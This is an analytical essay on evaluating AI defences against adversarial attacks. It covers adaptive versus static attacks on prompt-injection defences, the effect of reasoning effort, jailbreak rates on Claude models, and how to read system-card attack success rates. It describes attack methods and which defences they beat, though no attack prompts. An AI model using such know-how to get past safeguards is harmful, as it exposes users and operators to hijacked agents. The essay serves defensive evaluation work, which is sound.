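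Researchers who worked on image classifiers had to relearn that a defence can fail against attackers who know how it works. An attacker can alter an image so slightly that people see no difference but a classifier gets it wrong. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were presented as secure against white-box attackers, who have full access to the model. Seven worked by depriving the attacker of useful gradients. New attacks defeated six of those seven completely and one partially.

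One of the seven defences recoded each pixel in a way that blocked ordinary gradient attacks. Its designers combined it with adversarial training (training on attacked images) and reported 80% accuracy under attack. A better attack cut this to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved alone. Another defence randomly resized and padded each image. Its designers called an attack over more of the random choices "computationally impossible", but Athalye and colleagues averaged over those choices and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero.

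By 2020 nearly all new defences came with a test that their designers called adaptive. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked 13 defences from leading conferences and found attacks on every one that did substantially better than the original tests. Often the designers had reused an attack that someone else had adapted to an older defence. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones they replaced, but no single attack would have worked on all 13. Tramèr and colleagues therefore conclude that adapting an attack cannot be automated. They reported on every defence they initially chose, but they chose the 13 to illustrate different ideas, so the result does not give a failure rate for defences in general.

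### Twelve defences for language models

Nasr and colleagues argue that tests of language model defences are worse than tests of image defences were a decade ago, because most reuse a fixed list of attacks or run a generic optimiser with little compute. They attacked 12 defences, choosing for each the methods they thought most likely to work.

| Type of defence | Defences | Success of adaptive attacks |
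|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training on examples of attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 90% or more for three, 71% for PIGuard |
| A check that the attacker does not know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case, 95% for MELON |

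There were four kinds of attack. The first used gradients. The second used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model on the scores of its earlier attempts. In the third, a language model repeatedly altered the most promising attacks found so far, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The fourth consisted of human attacks from a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes.

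Spotlighting marks which parts of the prompt the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Nasr and colleagues report that static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defences, while the search succeeded more than 95% of the time. The static rate depends heavily on the underlying model. The 1% is for Spotlighting on a model already trained against prompt injection. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same static attack got past Spotlighting 28% of the time.

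On GPT-5 Mini, the static attack never succeeded, while the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios with no defence and 47% with Spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompting defences add no robustness, but with 80 scenarios, this 28-point gap is too large to be explained by the choice of scenarios alone. They expect a larger search budget to raise the attacker's success rate on this model, but they did not test a larger budget.

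People did better than the search. In 29 scenarios that both attempted, the search succeeded in 69%, and at least one person succeeded in each scenario. This compares a single run of the search with many people, but the best individual who tried all 29 also did better than the search, with a success rate of 75%.

Nasr and colleagues left out systems in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, so the study does not show that every defence fails. They excluded these systems because planted instructions cannot change the plan, and the attacks would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios. Such systems can handle fewer kinds of task.

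None of the 12 defences relies on longer reasoning, so the result applies to reasoning only by analogy. Researchers have mostly tested reasoning as a defence with static attacks too. GPT-5 Mini is a reasoning model, and the static attack never succeeded against it, but the search succeeded in 47% to 81% of scenarios, depending on the added defence. A reasoning model can therefore withstand a static attack and still have a serious weakness, but these figures do not show whether more reasoning would have reduced it.

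In five of the competition's challenges with no added defence, people attacked Gemini 2.5 Flash both with a reasoning budget of 16,000 tokens and without that setting. The share of successful submissions was lower with the budget in two challenges (from 28.8% to 10.7% in one) and higher in three (from 2.9% to 12.8% in one). Each challenge covered only one scenario, and participants chose how much effort to put into each, so this comparison is too rough to settle the question.

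### The case against reasoning as a defence

The argument that adaptive attackers can undo the gains from longer reasoning has four premises:

1. Most of the measured gains come from attacks that nobody tuned against longer reasoning.
2. Defences that resist static attacks often fail against adaptive ones.
3. Attackers can adapt to longer reasoning in particular.
4. Once they have adapted, their attacks succeed about as often at high effort as at low effort.

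The first premise is largely true. The main exception is the blind test by Zaremba and colleagues, in which people adapted their attacks at each compute level and still needed about twice as many attempts at the highest level as at the lowest.

Two 2026 papers found that attacks succeeded more often when they were adapted to the target. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* trained a separate attacking model from scratch against each target. The success rate against Phi-4-reasoning was 30% with fixed templates and 97% with the trained attacker. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* reported average success rates, for one small model, of 21.7% for the strongest static attack on each defence and 41.8% for the strongest adaptive attack. The adaptive attacks ran only on 40 cases chosen for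 their vulnerability, so their success rate would probably have been lower on a random sample.

Some defences do hold up. The same study of Phi-4-reasoning tested two kinds of safety training. Fixed templates succeeded 1% of the time against the first and 0% against the second, so the two looked about equally good. The trained attacker succeeded 0% of the time against the first and 15.3% against the second. *AttriGuard* (2026) reports that its defence limited an attack modelled on the one by Nasr and colleagues to a success rate of 6.6% on a Gemini model and 9.8% on a Llama model, with 200 queries per case. The defence's designers ran this test themselves, after adjusting the defence to give a wider safety margin, and others may find better attacks.

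The third premise also has support. Attackers can shorten or lengthen a model's reasoning, and they can also target its content. Illendula, Livingston and colleagues (2026) found in *I Think, Therefore I Attack* that prompt injections tailored to a particular reasoning model succeeded in up to 50% of runs, while ordinary injections with the same goals never succeeded.

The fourth premise is the least certain. *Strong but Brittle* (2025) tested attacks aimed at the reasoning of gpt-oss models, and two of them succeeded more than 85% of the time at low, medium and high effort. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) attacked GPT-5 Mini on 50 goals at minimal, low and high effort. Its attack worked best at low effort, but the researchers concluded that raising effort did not reliably help. An attacker needs only one attack that works, so the premise may well be true for these models. These results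 do not show that every model has such a weakness, and the blind test with human attackers is evidence against that.

### Static and adaptive attacks on Claude models

A 2026 study of three Claude models gives an idea of the difference between static and adaptive attacks on recent systems. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked them with 7,826 harmful requests, and counted a success only if at least four of five judge models agreed. (This is the study in which about half of a tree search's successes against Fable 5 came at the first step.)

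| Attack | Feedback from the target | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encodings and templates | No | 0.17% | 0.04% | – |
| Persuasive rewording | No | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated revision | Yes | 7.66% | 4.70% | – |
| Tree search | Yes | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

Franco concludes that adaptive attacks beat static ones decisively. However, the rates in the first row are not directly comparable with the rest, because they are shares of attempts and each request was attempted six times. The tree search could query the model several times within one attempt. The encodings and templates had 80 successes against Opus 4.8, so they succeeded on at most about 1% of requests. The tree search succeeded on about eight times that many, so the difference is real but smaller than 8.52% against 0.17% suggests.

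Persuasive rewording is a static attack by the definition used here, because it gets no feedback from the target, but it did nearly as well as the tree search against Fable 5.1. Testing that model with only encodings and templates could have made static attacks look harmless.

The tree search and repeated revision are also generic methods. They get feedback, but Franco did not redesign them for each model, so an attacker who studied the model could probably achieve higher success rates.

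Two other differences affect comparisons between the models. The attacking model changed between rounds, so Fable 5.1 faced a different attacker from the other two. The models also often returned an empty response, which no judge can count as harmful. Across the tree search and persuasion attacks, Opus 4.8 responded to 91.0% of attempts and Fable 5 to 56.1%. Among attempts that drew a response, the tree search succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 9.7% against Fable 5. An attacker gains nothing from an empty response, so Fable 5's lower overall rate still describes the protection a user of that service gets, but it reflects how often the model answers rather than how safe its answers are. The study compared models, not effort levels, so it supports only the second premise.

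### When attackers have gradients or images

*Get RICH or Die Scaling*, presented at ICLR 2026, argues that the benefit of extra computation fades when attackers can use gradients or images, and examines when it returns. It starts from an experiment by Zaremba and colleagues in which 46% of altered images fooled a version of o1, and 39% still did at the highest level of computation. The paper proposes that extra computation helps more when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data, because the model can then understand the input well enough to follow its own instructions.

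Reasoning may fail because the model has too little useful information to reason from. In one example, the researchers took a picture of a coot, a black water bird, from a set of images that others had altered to fool AI models, and had several models describe it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then had to name the subject from each description. A model with no adversarial training described a person swimming, and Claude answered "seashore" at both low and high reasoning effort. A model with extensive adversarial training described a black bird that might be a duck, and from that Claude answered "redshank" at low effort and, correctly, "American coot" at high effort.

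In the main experiment, *Get RICH or Die Scaling* used gradients to make three models misidentify an object's shape, colour or texture. To increase the computation, the researchers added text that described the object correctly, told the model to believe the text over the image, and repeated the description up to five times. This table gives the average number of steps the attack needed when it could change each pixel by up to 64 of 255 brightness levels:

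| Adversarial training | No added text | Description repeated five times |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Extensive | 25.4 | 63.2 |

The added text substantially protected only the third model. With a limit of 16 brightness levels, the number of steps for the lightly trained model rose from 18.8 to 27.2. This fits the hypothesis, but the standard errors are about 7 steps.

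The researchers optimised this attack separately for each amount of added text, so it was adaptive. But the models read the correct answer more times instead of reasoning for longer, and this repetition adds emphasis as well as computation. The experiment also measures how much work the attack takes, so it cannot show that the best-trained model would resist a more patient attacker.

In a second set of experiments, the researchers did use reasoning, applying budget forcing to a model built on gpt-oss-20b. Thousands of reasoning tokens improved its accuracy on 200 altered images only if the researchers had first made its image-processing component more robust. This attack was static, because other researchers had made the images earlier using different models.

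Shorter chains of thought gave less clear results. On the same images, they raised accuracy by 6.5 percentage points for the model with no adversarial training, and by 9.5 and 11 points for the two models with some. Only the last two gains are significant at the paper's 1% level, but the first is significant at 5%, and the differences among the three gains may be due to chance.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* tests an adaptive attack and longer reasoning only in separate experiments. Its results make it plausible that reasoning and adversarial training strengthen each other. For text, the closest test of an adaptive attack against longer reasoning comes from Zaremba and colleagues, who optimised embeddings against o1-series models and found that longer reasoning helped only while the size of the embeddings was limited.

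### Tuning at one effort level and testing at another

An evaluator who uses a strong adaptive attack can still get a misleading result by tuning it at low effort, perhaps to save compute, and then testing it at both low and high effort. The attack will usually do worse at high effort, but this may only be because it was tuned on the low-effort model.

Suppose that an evaluator instead tunes a separate attack at each level and tests every attack at every level. The results might look like this invented table:

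| | Tested at low | Tested at medium | Tested at high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned at low | 60% | 38% | 15% |
| Tuned at medium | 52% | 58% | 36% |
| Tuned at high | 44% | 50% | 55% |

Someone who saw only the top row would conclude that high effort cuts the ASR from 60% to 15%. An attacker who tuned the attack at high effort would succeed 55% of the time. If T(a, b) is the ASR of an attack tuned at level a and tested at level b, the apparent gain splits into two parts:

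T(low, low) − T(low, high) = [T(low, low) − T(high, high)] + [T(high, high) − T(low, high)]

In the example, only 5 of the 45 percentage points are protection against an attacker who adapts to the effort level. The other 40 come from using an attack tuned for the wrong level.

Static attacks can cause the same problem. As Nasr and colleagues point out, published lists contain attacks that worked on earlier models, many of which did not reason before answering. Such a list resembles an attack tuned against a model using no reasoning effort.

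Evaluators should retune the attack at every effort level with an equal budget and publish the full table of results. An equal budget, whether in attempts or tokens, may still leave the attack less well tuned at high effort, where a working attack may take longer to find. Evaluators should therefore plot success against the tuning budget and check that the curve has levelled off. In the search by Nasr and colleagues, the curve usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries.

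Evaluators should also test on goals they did not use for tuning. In the study of Phi-4-reasoning, the trained attacker got past the weaker of the two kinds of safety training on 67% of the 15 goals it had trained on, but only 6% of the 85 new ones. The first figure matters for an attacker with one particular goal, and the second for one who wants an attack that works on many goals. The search results also varied a lot from run to run, so one tuning run at each level is not enough.

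The attack tuned at a given effort level is not always the best one at that level. Xu and colleagues built attacks on one model and tried them on others, and several worked better on the new models than on the original. An attacker would choose whichever attack works best at each level tested, so the evaluator should compare the highest figure in each column. If an attack tuned at low effort beats the one tuned at high effort when the model runs at high effort, the high-effort tuning probably went badly and the evaluator should repeat it.

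The blind test with human attackers came closest to this design, because the researchers also tried each prompt at the other compute levels. The published results average over the levels where the prompts came from, so readers cannot reconstruct the full table.

### Objections to testing with strong attackers

A defence that fails against an attacker with unlimited resources might still be good enough in practice, since real attackers have limits. Nasr and colleagues reply that they want to know whether a defence works, and that one which fails after a day on a cluster of ordinary GPUs should not count as secure in the way a good cipher does. Their search also needed fairly few queries, typically 13 to 110 to find its first working attack across the combinations of model and defence, excluding scenarios where it never found one. However, their attacker had some advantages that many real ones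 lack, such as seeing a detector's confidence scores.

A defence can also be worthwhile if it only makes attacks take more work. Nasr and colleagues accept this for detectors, which they consider useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers. Athalye and colleagues are stricter, and argue that a defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second. Which view is right depends on the attacker. Ten times the work may deter someone who has to repeat it for every goal, but not someone who finds one prompt that works everywhere and then shares it. A developer who relies on the extra work should report how much more an attack takes at high effort, measured with attacks tuned at that level. In the invented table, the work of adapting would be whatever it takes to get from 15% to 55%.

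The third objection is that a failed adaptive attack may simply have been weak. No experiment can rule this out, because no number of failed attacks can prove robustness. Athalye and colleagues list signs that an attack on an image classifier is underperforming, such as a black-box attack beating a white-box one, random guessing succeeding where the optimiser failed, or a larger permitted change not raising the success rate.

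Similar checks are possible for reasoning models. More queries should not lower the success rate, and the attack should work on a model known to be weak. Longer reasoning could make the feedback noisier, because the model may reach a different answer each time. The attacker's optimiser might then fail to find attacks that work, as happened with the image defences that relied on randomness. Averaging over several responses to each candidate attack would help to show whether noise is the problem.

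A developer can still make a claim that others can test, for example that no attack from the four families, tuned at high effort with 800 queries, succeeded on more than 5% of new goals.

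## Reading the figures that developers publish

When a company releases a new AI model, it usually publishes a system card describing the tests it ran beforehand. News reports often quote one attack success rate from a card without giving the number of attempts, the reasoning setting or the kind of attacker, which makes the figure easy to misread.

Anthropic's system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), Opus 4.6 (2026) and Opus 5 (2026) give detailed attack success rates for prompt injection. The Agent Red Teaming benchmark (ART) and its replacement, the Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark (IPI), use fixed attacks that people found in competitions held by the security company Gray Swan. Other tests use Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which refines its attacks through search and reinforcement learning, with some human input.

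This table gives the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The model had thinking (Anthropic's name for reasoning) turned on and no added safeguards.

| Model | Test | Attacks | Scenarios | Attempts | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Coding | Shade | 40 | 200 | 10.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | Computer use | Shade | 14 | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Tool use (ART) | Fixed | 19 | 100 | 21.7% |
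| Opus 4.6 | Coding | Shade | 40 | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use | Stronger Shade | 14 | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Browser | Adaptive | 389 | 10 | 2.1% |
| Opus 5 | Several tasks (IPI) | Fixed | 28 | 15 | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Coding | Shade, tuned on earlier models | 40 | 200 | 32.5% |
| Opus 5 | Computer use | Shade | 14 | 200 | 7.1% |
| Opus 5 | Browser | By professional red-teamers | 129 | 10 | 8.5% |

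Several of these percentages come from very few scenarios. Only the Opus 5 card gives the number of scenarios, which is 40 for coding and 14 for computer use. The tests in the earlier cards were evidently the same size, because their scenario percentages are all multiples of 1/40 and 1/14. The 78.6% for Opus 4.6 is 11 of 14 scenarios. The 0% in coding means that no attack succeeded in 40 scenarios, so attacks of this kind could still succeed in up to about 7% of similar scenarios.

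### Checking press reports against the cards

The two Shade results for Opus 4.6, 0% in a coding environment and 78.6% in computer use, came from different attackers. VentureBeat described them as the same attack moved to a graphical interface. Opus 4.5 with thinking had resisted every attack in the older version, so Anthropic and Gray Swan made a stronger attacker for the computer-use test. The older attacker also had a 0% success rate against Opus 4.6 with thinking in computer use. The gap between 0% and 78.6% therefore reflects the change of attacker at least as much as the change of task.

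VentureBeat also reported that a single attempt succeeds 17.8% of the time. One attempt at each of 14 scenarios could only give a multiple of 7.1%, so this must be an average over many attempts. It is probably the share of all 2,800 attempts that succeeded, because Anthropic labels the same column that way in the Opus 5 card. An average like this includes attempts that Shade made after learning from earlier ones, so a first attempt may succeed less often.

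For Opus 4.5, press reports give success rates of 4.7%, 33.6% and 63.0% for 1, 10 and 100 attempts, but differ on which test these figures come from. Anthropic published two ART charts for that model. One covers only prompt injections hidden in outside material, and the other adds jailbreaks and injections by the user. In the Opus 4.6 card, after correcting some grading errors, Anthropic put Opus 4.5's rate for hidden injections at 16.5% for 100 attempts. Regrading alone is unlikely to have cut 63.0% to 16.5%, so the press figures are probably from the combined chart. If so, they don't measure third-party prompt injection alone and aren't comparable with the 2.0% for Opus 5.

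Comparing figures from different cards can mislead, even when the test has the same name. In February 2026, Shade succeeded in none of the 40 coding scenarios against Opus 4.6. In the July card, it succeeded in 23 of 40 against Opus 4.8. The newer model may be worse at resisting attacks, but a better attacker seems the more likely explanation. Anthropic disclosed its changes to the browser test. For Opus 4.5, a language model judged the attacks, and Anthropic warned that it could produce false positives. By the Opus 5 card, a program judged them, and Anthropic had selected environments in which the model always sees the attack.

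### Whether successes cluster in a few scenarios

Readers can compare published rates for several attempts with a simple prediction from the one-attempt rate. If every scenario were equally vulnerable and attempts were independent, a one-attempt rate of 4.7% would rise to 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. The next table shows these predictions beside the published rates. All the published rates were measured with thinking on, except possibly the press figures, whose setting is unclear.

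| Result | One attempt | Attempts | Predicted | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, press figures | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, press figures | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | 100% | 78.6% |
| Opus 5, IPI | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, IPI | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |

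Every published rate is lower than predicted, which suggests that the successes cluster in some scenarios. Rounding doesn't explain the small gap for Opus 5 on IPI, since even a one-attempt rate of 0.15% would give a predicted rate of 2.2%. The clustering is directly visible in the last row, where a rate of 0.54% is about 15 successes in 2,800 attempts. All of them came from one of the 14 scenarios, in which about 7.5% of attempts succeeded.

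With an adaptive attacker, some of this clustering may come from the attacker rather than the model. Once Shade finds an attack that works, it may repeat that attack, which adds successful attempts without adding scenarios. Trying the same fixed attack twice would have a similar effect.

With this attacker, the 0.54% average understates the risk for users whose work resembles the one vulnerable scenario and overstates it for everyone else. Readers can't tell which group they are in, because the card does not identify the scenario.

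### Thinking on and off

Anthropic ran many of its tests on the same model with thinking on and with thinking off. This table collects the results without added safeguards, as a share of attempts. It leaves out repeats of the same test in a later card.

| Card and test | Model | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 card, coding | Opus 4.5 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Opus 4.5 card, coding | Sonnet 4.5 | 17.7% | 29.9% |
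| Opus 4.5 card, computer use | Opus 4.5 | 0% | 0.71% |
| Opus 4.5 card, computer use | Sonnet 4.5 | 14.2% | 28.4% |
| Opus 4.6 card, coding | Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 card, computer use, older attacker | Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0.29% |
| Opus 4.6 card, computer use, stronger attacker | Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.6 card, computer use, stronger attacker | Opus 4.5 | 28.0% | 35.4% |
| Opus 4.6 card, computer use, stronger attacker | Sonnet 4.5 | 41.8% | 19.0% |
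| Opus 4.6 card, browser | Opus 4.6 | 0.29% | 0.49% |
| Opus 4.6 card, browser | Opus 4.5 | 6.40% | 5.06% |
| Opus 4.6 card, browser | Sonnet 4.5 | 20.45% | 16.23% |
| Opus 5 card, coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.41% |
| Opus 5 card, coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 17.44% |
| Opus 5 card, coding | Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.29% |
| Opus 5 card, computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.39% |
| Opus 5 card, computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 6.21% |
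| Opus 5 card, computer use | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 6.04% |
| Opus 5 card, browser | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 4.30% |
| Opus 5 card, browser | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 17.8% |
| Opus 5 card, browser | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 1.01% |

The attack success rate was lower with thinking in 12 of the 21 comparisons, higher in eight and equal in one. It was lower in all four comparisons in the Opus 4.5 card, but in only four of the nine in the Opus 5 card.

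Results were also worse with thinking in ART, where attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded within 100 attempts in 21.7% of cases with thinking and 14.8% without. Anthropic called this a departure from earlier Claude models. It said thinking had made those models more robust, but in its browser test both older models did worse with thinking. Anthropic was still investigating the ART result when it published the card, but its investigation was limited because it had no access to the scenarios or the model's responses.

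The direction of thinking's effect can also depend on whether one counts attempts or scenarios. In computer use, thinking raised the share of successful attempts against Opus 4.8 but lowered the number of vulnerable scenarios from nine to seven. In the browser test, slightly fewer attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5 with thinking, but they covered nine scenarios instead of seven.

Anthropic gives no confidence intervals for these comparisons. It warns under most of the tables that its highlighting of the best scores ignores the margin of error, but doesn't say what the margin is. The Opus 5 card does include intervals for a test of conversations about elections (91% ± 4%, for example), so Anthropic chose to leave them out of the prompt injection tables. It does say that one difference, between 0.39% and 0.43%, is a single success in 2,800 attempts and could be noise.

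Other entries in the Opus 5 card suggest how large the noise can be. The card reports each Shade test with and without probes, which are detectors that inspect a tool's output before the model acts on it. In coding, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded in 8 of 40 scenarios without probes and 11 of 40 with them. Probes should not make a model easier to attack, so the increase is probably noise. In computer use, the Opus 5 comparison also changed direction when probes were added, with the lower attack success rate now occurring with thinking on.

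Readers can use the scenario counts to check roughly whether a difference could be due to chance. In coding, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios with thinking and in 8 without. Chance alone would produce a split this one-sided about 6% of the time if all 8 scenarios were among the 13, and about 38% of the time if the two sets had no scenario in common. The card does not list the scenarios, but under either assumption this is weak evidence that thinking makes Opus 5 easier to attack. Opus 5 also sometimes writes tool calls as plain text with thinking off, which could explain part of the difference.

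The differences for Opus 4.8 are harder to attribute to chance. In coding, attacks succeeded in 23 of 40 scenarios with thinking and 38 without, a gap too large to be chance regardless of how much the two sets of successful scenarios overlap. In the browser test, attacks succeeded in 81 of 129 scenarios with thinking and 60 without. That gap is also too large to be chance, unless the two sets overlap unusually little. Thinking therefore seems to have made the model much more resistant to attacks in coding and much less resistant in the browser.

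The Sonnet 4.5 results suggest one reason this could happen. In computer use, thinking halved the older attacker's success rate, from 28.4% to 14.2%, but more than doubled the stronger attacker's, from 19.0% to 41.8%. With thinking off, the stronger attacker did worse than the older one. Anthropic wanted a stronger attacker after Opus 4.5 with thinking had stopped every attack, so the new one may be strong mainly against models that think. This is a guess, because the cards do not state which thinking setting Shade learned against. But if an attacker tuned on one setting does worse on the other, none of the Shade comparisons isolates the effect of thinking.

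None of these tests varied the effort level. They only compare thinking with no thinking.

### Fixed attacks and a generous threat model

All three cards warn that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security". The warning applies to the most quoted figures for Opus 5, the 0.2% and 2.0% on IPI. That benchmark consists of 1,130 attacks that Gray Swan's contestants found against other models. They are strong attacks, chosen because they worked on several of those models, but none was designed for Opus 5.

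Shade was also less adaptive in the Opus 5 coding test than its description suggests. Anthropic says the attacker learned on earlier models and then attacked the new ones in the same scenarios. The attacker benefits from earlier practice in those scenarios, but it could have missed weaknesses specific to Opus 5.

In other ways the tests favour the attacker. Anthropic calls the threat model deliberately permissive, because real attackers rarely know the exact task in advance and risk detection if they try 200 times. It argued in the Opus 4.6 card that real attacks would therefore probably succeed less often. That is reasonable for an attacker who targets one company's agent, but less convincing for one who plants text on a public web page that thousands of agents read, since each visit is another attempt.

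Having people attack the new model directly would be a better test. Anthropic did this for Claude Sonnet 5 in a live bug bounty, which that model's card describes, but the bounty for Opus 5 was not ready when its card came out.

The rates without safeguards also describe a system that some customers never use, since Claude Cowork, the product in the browser test, always runs with at least the probes. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of the 129 scenarios, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. The rate with safeguards is the relevant one for a company choosing a product, but a researcher studying how thinking affects the model needs the rate without them.

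### Comparing companies

The Opus 5 card includes indirect prompt injection results for other companies' models, all with thinking on. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 16.5% against Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company. For OpenAI's models, the rates were 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 30.4% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

This is much fairer than comparing two companies' separate tests, since every model faced the same attacks with the same number of attempts. With 28 scenarios, the 18-point gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would have a standard error of at most about 8 points if the two models' weak spots were unrelated, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Anthropic also tested its own models without safeguards and the others through their public interfaces, which may include safeguards, so any effect of this difference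 would have made the other models look better.

Some problems remain. The effort level behind "thinking on" is not stated, and companies' default levels differ. Anthropic ran the comparison and helped to build the benchmark, along with government institutes in Britain and the United States and other developers. As Anthropic points out, the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is not comparable, because people collected the attacks by attacking that model, and attacks that already worked on it will do well against it. A fair ranking of Google's models would need attacks collected on other models, or new attacks tuned separately for each model.

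According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. The second figure means a failure rate of 2.87%, close to the 3.1% that Anthropic measured for one attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol. But the models and tests are different, so the resemblance could easily be a coincidence.

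Comparing 2.87% with the 2.0% for Opus 5, which covers 15 attempts, would be an even worse mistake. If 2.87% is a one-attempt rate, the rate within 15 attempts could be anywhere from 2.87%, if attacks always succeed in the same few scenarios, to 35%, if all scenarios are equally vulnerable. To compare results on the indirect test, which is more relevant for agents, a reader would need OpenAI's rate at 15 attempts, along with its attacks, effort level and safeguards.

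Comparisons of this kind may become harder as models improve. Anthropic retired ART because its models had been at or near the best possible score for several releases. *GPT-Red* (2026) likewise reports that OpenAI's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests. OpenAI responded by training its own automated attacker, GPT-Red, which it also uses to make its models more robust. A model trained against GPT-Red may resist it well but still be vulnerable to an attacker it wasn't trained against, so a low success rate for GPT-Red would be hard to compare with a low rate for Shade.

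Each new model also needs its own results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model so far on IPI. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced their successors in November. The 2.0% for Opus 5 does not apply to any of these models, nor does the 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol apply to GPT-6.2 Astra.

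Readers can reasonably compare two companies' models when one tester ran the same attacks on both, with the same number of attempts, and did not collect those attacks from either model. On that basis, Opus 5 resisted the IPI attacks better than GPT-5.6 Sol did in July 2026. The published figures don't show which model would do better against an attacker who had studied it, or whether either would be safer at a higher effort level.
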